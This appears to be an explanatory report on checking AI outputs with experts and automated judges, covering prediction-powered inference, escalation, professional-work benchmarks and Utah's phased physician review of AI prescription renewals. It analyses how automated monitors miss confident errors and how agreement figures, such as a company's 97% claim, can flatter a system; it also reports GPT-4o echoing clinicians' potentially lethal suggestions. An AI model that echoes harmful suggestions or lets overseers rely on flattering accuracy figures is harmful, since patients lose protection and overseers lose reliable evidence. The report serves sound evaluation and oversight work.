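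The margin is a tenth of the humans' disagreement. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above about 0.56 for the judge to pass.

Omar and colleagues require evidence that any loss of reliability from replacing a human rater with a judge is small, and they adjust the margin for the size of the panel. This is more demanding than the usual check, in which researchers swap a judge into the panel and look for a significant change. Croxford and colleagues ran the usual check with o3-mini and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. But a small study can miss a real change, and replacing one rater in a panel of seven has little effect anyway.

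The researchers tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%). With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 47%. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. Results depended heavily on the task, and some datasets had no judge that passed.

One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked good judges. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for a task with clear answers, but judging a discharge summary is very different from classifying photographs.

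Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement on some medical criteria is below 0.2. Kappa for verifiability was 0.09 in the OpenEvidence comparison, and reliability was below 0.2 for several of the psychiatrists' criteria. If a judge passed the test on these criteria, it would mostly mean that the human ratings contained little consistent judgment to reproduce.

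The test needs at least three ratings per output, and existing medical data often has fewer. The OpenEvidence comparison averaged 1.9 ratings per question, and most of the HealthBench cases that physicians graded had two. A hospital planning a new study could meet the requirement by collecting three ratings for each of 100 outputs, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes per rating.

### Decision-impact analysis

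These tests all measure how closely a judge matches a panel, regardless of how the ratings will be used. Decision-impact analysis instead counts the decisions that would change if the judge's verdicts replaced the experts' on outputs the experts have already rated. Pakull and colleagues used this method in their audit of German hospital texts and recommend using it to decide when a judge is good enough to deploy. A hospital could, for example, reject any judge that misses more than 2% of serious errors, however high its kappa.

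The result of a replacement test depends heavily on what counts as a decision. In the audit, the judge often disagreed with the experts about whether a human-written or an AI-written discharge summary was better. But nobody acts on a single comparison, and a hospital choosing between the two sources would have made the same choice using either the experts' ratings or the judge's. The experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time, and the judge preferred it 66.3% of the time. The judge's ratings would, however, have made the difference look much smaller, with the human-written summaries leading by 33 percentage points instead of 77.

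A judge that rarely disagrees with physicians can still change a decision. The Mayo Clinic judge and the physicians rarely disagreed, and the judge put the accuracy of the clinic's chatbot at 71.1%, compared with the physicians' 72.2%. The chatbot would have met a 70% requirement with either set of ratings, but if the clinic had required 72%, it would have passed with the physicians' ratings and failed with the judge's.

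A team should therefore write down the decision and the threshold before it sees the judge's scores, because afterward it can usually find a threshold at which the judge and the panel agree. The team can also repeat the analysis on random resamples of the outputs to see how often the decision would change by chance, even with the same physicians.

The most ambitious test of this kind in medicine so far had a favourable result. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called PrecepTron on physicians' scores and used it to regrade the answers from five published studies of clinical reasoning. It reproduced the main findings of all five, including that GPT-4 did as well as or better than physicians who had only conventional resources, and that o1 performed on par with internists on emergency department cases.

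PrecepTron is a 32-billion-parameter model that a hospital can run on a single large graphics processor. Buckley and colleagues trained it on between two and 46 scored cases per task and left those cases out of the regrading. On three of five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other.

Untrained judges would have been riskier. On one set of difficult diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average score of 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57% using the same rubric. A study reporting an absolute score could have reached quite different conclusions depending on the judge it used.

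The five successful reproductions are still a fairly easy test. PrecepTron learned from the kind of panel that graded the original studies, so it may have reproduced that panel's leniency. Buckley and colleagues suspect this in one case, where it gave GPT-5 a top score for a borderline diagnosis. Reproducing "main findings" is also a loose standard, because a large difference between two groups can still show up despite a lot of grading error. In a harder test, PrecepTron and a new panel of physicians would both regrade studies with close results. If the new panel changed as many conclusions as PrecepTron did, PrecepTron would be as good a replacement as another group of physicians.

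### Prediction-powered inference

A team can combine physicians with a judge. The judge scores every output, physicians score a small random sample, and the team uses the physicians' scores to correct the judge's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method for science in general in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, with examples from fields including astronomy and genomics.

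Suppose a judge scores $N$ outputs, and both the judge and physicians score $n$ others. With $J$ for the judge's scores and $H$ for the physicians', the estimate of the average physician score is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i}_{\text{judge's average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j)}_{\text{correction}}$$

If the judge gives 20,000 summaries an average of 4.3 out of 5, and physicians score a sample of 200 an average of 0.4 lower than the judge does, the estimate is 3.9. The correction removes the judge's average bias, however large it is. The variance of the estimate is

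$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{H-J}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and $\sigma_{H-J}$ that of the differences. Say the judge's scores and the physicians' both have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the differences have one of 0.6. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{20{,}000} + \frac{0.6^2}{200}} = \sqrt{0.00005 + 0.0018} \approx 0.043$$

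The 200 physician scores alone would give a standard error of $1.0/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.071$. To reach 0.043 without the judge, physicians would have to review about 540 summaries. At ten minutes per summary, the 340 extra reviews would take 57 hours, worth about $7,600 at the average US physician's wage. The 20,000 judge scores would cost about $1,000 at o3-mini's price of 5 cents each.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences. Even if the judge scored a billion summaries, the standard error would only fall to 0.042.

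The saving depends on how closely the judge's scores track the physicians'. A standard deviation of 0.6 for the differences corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. With a poor judge, the method can do worse than the physicians' scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. The table shows how many ordinary reviews the 200 would be equivalent to at different correlations, assuming equal spreads and 20,000 judge scores. Apart from 0.82, the correlations are the lowest, median and highest from Li and colleagues' review of medical judges.

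| Correlation between judge and physicians | Original method | With PPI++ weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 170 | 240 |
| 0.69 | 320 | 380 |
| 0.82 | 540 | 600 |
| 0.94 | 1,540 | 1,600 |

Physicians' inconsistency limits how much a judge can add to their reviews. At a single-physician reliability of 0.43, even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.66 with one physician's ratings, so 200 reviews combined with the judge's scores would be at most as precise as about 350 reviews alone. Averaging several physicians' ratings per summary would raise the correlation, but for the same number of reviews, using one physician per summary still gives the most precise estimate.

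The correction is valid only if physicians review a random sample of the summaries. If they review only the ones that look suspicious, the estimate will be wrong. The method estimates what physicians would have said, so it doesn't remove errors that physicians share. It also corrects only the average score, so a summary that the judge scored too high keeps its score.

The formula can also understate the uncertainty about rare harms. If a system harms one patient in 1,000, a sample of 200 outputs will probably include no harmful ones. If the judge flags nothing either, every difference between its ratings and the experts' is zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But by the rule of three, 200 clean reviews are still consistent with a harm rate of up to 1.5%.

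Researchers evaluating medical language models do not seem to use prediction-powered inference yet, which is surprising because many already collect scores from both judges and physicians. A team with a judge's scores on thousands of outputs and physicians' scores on a random few hundred of them could apply it without collecting new data.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues show that the saving has a ceiling when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. In that case, no correction method can make a physician's review worth more than two. The proof applies under these conditions:

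- The physicians' verdicts and the judge's are both binary, such as acceptable or unacceptable.
- The outputs that physicians review are a uniform random sample.
- The method is unbiased, so that it gives the right pass rate on average, and it uses only the verdicts, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge agrees with the physicians on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the model gets right.

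The reasoning has two steps. First, no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weighting, which makes each review worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the physicians'. Second, under the last condition, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half. The limit is therefore 2, however many outputs the judge scores.

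The example with 20,000 summaries is outside these conditions because its scores run from 1 to 5 and its $\rho^2$ is about 0.67. The Mayo Clinic results are binary if each answer counts as either correct or incorrect, but the limit doesn't apply to them because the judge agreed with physicians on 93.4% of answers, while the chatbot got only 72.2% right. The correlation is 0.84, which makes a physician's review worth up to 3.4 reviews.

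Now suppose the clinic improves the chatbot until 95% of its answers are correct, while the judge still catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. The judge's agreement with physicians rises to about 94.8%, which is now just below the chatbot's accuracy. Combined with the judge's ratings, each physician review is worth only 1.7 reviews used alone. Wrong answers have become so rare that more than half of the judge's flags are false alarms.

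This result is a problem for medicine because hospitals should only use systems that are right nearly all the time. If 99% of a system's outputs are acceptable, a judge would have to agree with physicians more than 99% of the time to avoid the limit.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, most judges gave less than a twofold gain. On a large multiple-choice test, the leading models of 2024 exceeded that only when they judged a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot conversations, the gain stayed below two for every model. Judges that gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict did somewhat better, but their gain still didn't exceed two for the strongest models.

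The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. A judge may be this much more accurate if judging is much easier than answering, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Access to a reference answer or approved guidance gives a judge this sort of advantage, and a trained judge such as PrecepTron may have it too.

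Another approach relies on assumptions about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of true and false positives in the estimate. If those rates were known and stable, a team could correct the judge's pass rate with few or no new reviews. But they can differ between models and between kinds of output, and physicians would have to spend time checking that they still hold.

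### Sending uncertain cases to physicians

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average, but a hospital also wants to stop individual bad outputs. With escalation, the judge rates the outputs it can rate with high confidence, and a physician reviews the rest. A hospital can escalate an output when the judge reports low confidence, when the judges in a jury disagree, or when the judge declines to give a verdict. It can also escalate every output that the judge flags for a possible error, which is how Pakull and colleagues think the best current judges could be used.

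Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 patient letters, of which 100 contain a serious error. The judge catches 90 of those, close to the best result in the audit, and also flags 20% of the harmless letters. Physicians then read 2,070 letters instead of 10,000, almost 80% fewer, but ten letters with serious errors go out no matter how carefully the physicians read the flagged ones. Based on the audit's confidence interval for the miss rate, that number could be anywhere from 5 to 18.

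Escalating only the cases where a judge model reports low confidence misses its confident errors. For example, a judge that lacks information about a drug interaction can give a confident rating to a letter that ignores it. Adding more judges helps only if they have different gaps in their knowledge.

Current judges also seem to signal uncertainty too rarely. Most of the judges in Philipp and colleagues' study almost never declined to rate an answer, and two of the strongest rated all 19,000. If a hospital had used either of those two and sent experts only the answers it declined to rate, the experts would have received none, although both judges might have declined more often at higher reasoning settings.

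Physicians can check for confident errors by reading some of the letters that the judge approved. In the example, ten of the 7,930 approved letters contain a serious error, or about one in 800. A random sample of 200 would miss all ten 78% of the time. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 800, physicians would have to read about 2,400 approved letters and find no serious errors. This would more than double their workload, but they would not need to repeat it for every batch if the system and the judge stayed the same.

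Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain on uncertain cases can bias a comparison if it abstains more often on one model's outputs than on another's. If a team drops those cases, a model with many doubtful answers may look better than it is. The team can include them by having physicians rate them, but can't treat them as typical of all outputs. Physicians should also rate a random sample of the cases the judge was sure about, and the team should weight each group by its share of the total.

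The Mayo Clinic judge gives a confidence level with every label, so its developers could check the levels it gave to the 35 wrong answers it approved. If most were low, escalating low-confidence labels would have caught those errors with little extra work. If most were high, physicians would need to keep checking even the answers the judge approves with high confidence.

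## Law, finance and other professional work

Physicians have to read at least a sample of medical outputs because no program can establish that a discharge summary is correct. Programs can do more of the checking in some other fields, and the amount of expert review still needed depends largely on how much they can check.

| Work | What a program can check | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
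| Formal proof | Every step of the argument | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Software | Whether the code passes its tests | Whatever the tests leave out |
| Financial analysis | Arithmetic | Assumptions and conclusions |
| Legal advice | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they apply, and what is missing |
| Design | Whether the files open | Whether a client would accept the work |

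### Proofs and software

Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean so that a program can check every step against the rules of logic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Once the program accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it to know that it is valid.

People still have to read the theorem's statement, because the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem that uses it can be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line of basic arithmetic, so a mathematician can check the statement in minutes. The statements of other theorems depend on pages of definitions, where an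 error is easier to miss.

Code can pass its tests and still fail expert review. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can't detect faults in anything it doesn't cover. Four maintainers of open-source projects, the people who decide which changes go into the code, reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They weren't told where the patches came from. They also reviewed a set of human-written patches that their projects had previously accepted, and turned down about a third of them. Even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have turned down about half of the AI-written patches.

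Some of the rejected AI patches were only untidy, but others did not fix the problem or broke something else. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so the share rejected may well be lower now.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers may write a test to validate one specific change, and a different but equally correct solution can then fail it. This seems to have been rare in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 problems and found an acceptable patch for only one problem.

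### Comparing finished work in GDPval

A legal memo or a market forecast has no set of tests to pass, so experts have to read it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work from 44 occupations in areas such as law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed 1,320 tasks from their own work, and the OpenAI team tested models on 220 of them. For each task, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled results.

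The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The reviewers may sometimes have guessed which result came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Reviewers took 109 minutes on average to assess a task for the first time, which cost $86 at median wages. Three reviewers graded each of three outputs per task, so every model needed 1,980 comparisons. At 109 minutes each, that comes to about 3,600 hours and $170,000. The hospital in the earlier example needed less than a quarter of those hours to compare four models. The real total was probably lower, because reviewers could rank several results together and would have worked faster on a task they had already seen.

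Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human won. The agreement between two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ is then

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Agreement between experts averaged 71%. On this measure, two experts guessing at random would agree at least 50% of the time, so the chance-corrected figure is at most (0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.42. Despite their long experience, these professionals did not agree much more than physicians often do.

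OpenAI's automated grader, which used GPT-5, agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If 50 points of each figure are due to chance, the grader's agreement beyond chance was 16 points, about a quarter less than the experts' 21. The grader also did worse on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it is biased towards answers like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, and they still recommend expert comparison.

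A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's work, they rated about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the experts thought GPT-5's output was better than the human's.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first, reviewing its result, and redoing the task whenever the result was not good enough. If the model takes $M$ minutes, the review $R$ and the human's own work $H$, and the model wins with probability $w$, the expected time is

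$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast, and won 39% of the time. If a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing the model's output and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where the model doesn't win, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been slower than without a model.

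Review time limits how much better models can speed up the work. By the same formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 that always won would make the work 3.6 times as fast, because a professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. These figures are rough, since checking one result may take less time than comparing it with another.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work. Its 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, include architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared the agent's files with the client's brief and the professional's version, then decided by majority vote.

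The team first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, about a tenth as long as in GDPval, probably because many failures were obvious. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and almost 18% of the agents' results had corrupted or unusable files.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that people can recognise acceptable work. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' results and could also call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time. Chance would produce about 33%, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.36.

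Agents have since improved a great deal. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* scores Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. When evaluators accept 41.3% of results, chance agreement is only about 52%, so measuring their agreement again would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and thought evaluators might then need more time and experience.

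The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the evaluators with an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate, then tested it on two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
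|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models still correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. The judge could help a developer compare agents, but it would have badly misled a company that used it to decide whether an agent was ready for use.

The earlier models were a poor basis for setting the judge's threshold. Assuming each model attempted all 240 projects, people accepted only about 32 results in total, and a judge can match that total while accepting different results. The newer agents probably also produced more work that looked finished but wasn't, which was rare in the work the judge had assessed before.

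The Center's explanation is that judging these projects takes many of the same skills as doing them. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and current agents are weak at using such software. Judges may therefore not improve until agents do, and the better agents' own mistakes may be harder to find.

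A model that earns two-thirds of the points on a rubric may still leave a colleague to find and fix the remaining third. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

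### Lawyers and automated judges

The most favourable legal evidence for automated judges comes from exam questions. For *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of 0.49. Weighted kappa, unlike correlation, falls when some experts mark more strictly than others, so the experts may have agreed more on how the answers ranked than on how many points each deserved.

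*LEXam* then ran the alternative annotator test with no margin in the judge's favour. The test compared the judge, which combined the scores of several models, with each of three experts in turn. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, the judge was closer than the expert to the average of the other two experts. This is a much stronger result than a pass that depends on the usual margin of 0.2 for experts.

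But an expert can lose this test just by being strict. Suppose a lawyer ranks all the answers as two colleagues do but scores each one two points lower. A judge that is always one point off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, would beat this lawyer on all 50 answers, even though its ranking would be worse. Correcting each expert's scores for strictness before the test would show how much of the judge's win came from differences in strictness.

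Agreement can be higher when lawyers score separate qualities. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers gave 435 answers to bar exam questions separate scores from 1 to 10 for use of the facts, articles of law cited, and analysis. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.74. The answers came from five different models, so larger differences in quality may also have raised agreement.

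Results on court cases are less even. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark on writing appeal judgments, four legal experts checked an automated judge on 50 cases. The automated judge's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the experts' for consistency with the verdict, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. The lower figure gives a lawyer good reason to question the paper's description of the alignment as robust, since an argument based on the wrong facts can lose a case even if its reasoning is sound.

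In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators read models' analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step in the reasoning was present, but kappa was only 0.14, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of the ratings. The ratings in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) were also mostly identical, but that paper reports Gwet's AC2. It never fell below 0.93, even though the two annotators gave exactly the same score only 64.3% of the time on one criterion. When nearly every output gets the same rating, neither statistic shows whether lawyers, or a judge, would notice a bad output.

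Some researchers compare automated judges only with each other. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which covers legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, found that four automated judges ranked models almost identically (Kendall's W was 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings). The paper takes this agreement as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. The judges could also have agreed because they share a preference for long or well-organised answers, which only a comparison with lawyers' ratings could reveal.

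### Confidentiality, outcomes and opponents

As in medicine, the main difficulties in law and finance are that qualified reviewers are scarce, agree only moderately with one another and have a lot to read. Both fields differ from medicine in who may see the work and what happens to it afterwards.

Confidentiality limits which tasks researchers can test. GDPval leaves out tasks that require personal information. Medical researchers face a similar problem, but they can often remove names and dates from a patient's record and still have a useful case. Removing the names from documents about a planned merger may not be enough, because the industry, price and date can identify the companies. A law firm may therefore have to use its own lawyers to review outputs about real clients, even if outside experts have tested the model on other work.

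Outcomes can also take years to appear. A common formula values a business at

$$\frac{C}{r-g}$$

where $C$ is next year's cash flow, $r$ the return that investors require and $g$ the long-term growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million and a required return of 8%, the business is worth $167 million at 2% growth and $200 million at 3%. A program can confirm both calculations, but an analyst has to judge which growth rate is reasonable. Years later, the actual growth still won't settle whether the analyst judged well, since a recession can spoil a sensible forecast. A physician's diagnosis often gets a clearer answer, and sooner, from a biopsy or laboratory test.

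Researchers can use court decisions as an answer key, but a higher court can overturn a decision, and a lawyer who gave good advice can still lose. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers checked whether models' answers to 44 problems, which raised 300 legal issues in all, covered each issue and predicted the right conclusion. This is a narrower task than judging the quality of a whole answer.

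In court, opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and they will tell the judge if they find that a cited case doesn't exist or doesn't support the argument. Medicine has no routine equivalent. But this scrutiny comes only after filing, when an error can already harm the client, and it does little to reveal omissions, because opposing lawyers have no reason to mention a good argument that the brief left out. In a contract negotiation, they may keep quiet about a mistake that favours their client.

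## Medical systems in use: reducing review in steps and measuring patient outcomes

Physicians who review the outputs of a medical AI system may be doing any of three jobs:

| Job | When it happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Before release | Estimating how often the system is wrong |
| Sampling | In use, after outputs have taken effect | Noticing new or rare failures |
| Approval | In use, before each output takes effect | Stopping individual bad outputs |

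A physician who reads and signs a discharge letter drafted by a model is approving the letter, which is not the same as evaluating the model, even if physicians read every letter. Physicians approving letters have other patients waiting and lack the time that evaluators set aside to look for errors. They also usually see the model's draft before forming their own view.

### Deferring to the AI's answer

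*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured how wrong AI answers affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Forty-four physicians, all with some training in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult answers from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six answers. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups had the same AI answers for the other three cases, so the loss on the altered ones was probably about twice as large.

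The physicians could ignore the AI and look things up elsewhere. They were also working on test cases, and half of the AI's answers contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. A physician who sees one error in a hundred letters has more reason to trust the next letter, so physicians could defer to the AI more in ordinary work.

Deference also makes approval records a poor measure of quality. Suppose an AI gets 5% of letters wrong and physicians correct 60% of those. The records show corrections to 3% of letters. If the physicians become less careful and correct only 40% of the errors, the figure drops to 2%, and the system seems to have improved.

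Clinicians' opinions can also influence the models. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave eight models 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate did not fall at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters thought could kill the patient.

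If a physician tells a model what she suspects and the model agrees, she hasn't necessarily had a second opinion. Their judgements are independent only if each answers before seeing the other's view. A hospital could arrange this for a random sample of cases, but doing it for every case would save the physician no time.

### Utah's three phases

Utah is trying to phase out physician approval of AI prescription renewals. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service, for $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that about 190 medicines are eligible, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then either recommends a renewal or passes the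 case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, originally set these phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
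2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself, and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

In phase one, reviewers approve and evaluate every output. In phase two, they no longer approve outputs but still check every one. In phase three, they check only a sample, plus any cases the AI escalates.

Some news reports of these terms differ from the signed agreement. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class, but the agreement set 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI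 prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of all 1,000.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for that rate. For Legion Health, another company that uses AI to renew prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a rate above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second.

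A third company, Nolla Health, has permission for its AI to issue new prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's phases, which are shorter. The last column uses the rule of three to show how high the rate of harmful prescriptions could still be if physicians found none in the first batch.

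| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | All reviewed afterwards | Later sampling | Possible harm rate after a clean first batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 per medication group | Next 1,000 | 5–10% monthly | 1.2% |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample | 1.2% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample | 3% |

### What the batches can show

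A harm rate of 1.2%, or about one patient in 83, would be far too high for routine renewals, so the 1,000 reviews in phase two are essential. If physicians find no harmful renewals in those either, the upper limit on the harm rate across all 1,250 reviews falls to 0.24%. But phase two reviews take place after patients have their drugs, so physicians who find a harmful renewal can only try to reach the patient in time.

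These limits describe an average over many drugs. Under the original rule, Doctronic could have left phase one after little more than one patient per drug. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each drug group is an improvement, but some groups may be large. The agreement's drug list has about 40 cardiovascular drugs, so if they form one group, each gets about six reviews on average. Common drugs will get most of those reviews, and a rarely used drug could reach phase two without any.

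To exceed 98% agreement, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests, but a system that meets this requirement could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. In phase two, nine disagreements in 1,000 would pass, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 1.6%. A disagreement is much less serious than a harm, since the physician may only want a recent blood test. Because an agreement threshold counts dangerous renewals the same as trivial disagreements, it should come with a separate limit on dangerous renewals.

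The monthly samples could be very small. Nonalgorithmic cites data on 2,317 refill requests from January to September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or at most about 67 a month, so a 10% sample would be about seven renewals a month. Even if reviewers found no harm in a full year of these samples, the harm rate could still be almost 4%. Renewals may increase quickly once physicians no longer have to approve them, but a fixed minimum number of reviews would be safer than a percentage.

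Under the agreement, a language model also reviews every patient interaction. If the physicians' monthly sample is random, the state could use prediction-powered inference to combine the model's reviews with the physicians' few reviews and get more precise estimates.

### Results so far

In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and asked for more information, such as laboratory results, on the rest. A second physician then reviewed those requests. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate. Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began.

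The company's public claim of 97% agreement with doctors probably refers to this last figure. It is flattering because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so their review could only raise the result. If they had also checked the approved renewals and asked for more information in 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83%. The 91% from the first review is the better figure to use. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion.

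The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about fainting, for example, a physician reading its notes might see nothing wrong with renewing a blood pressure drug. Calling a random sample of patients and taking their histories again would catch such omissions.

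The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. As with automated judges, a system can meet that standard and still miss the rare dangerous case. But about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements so far posed anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

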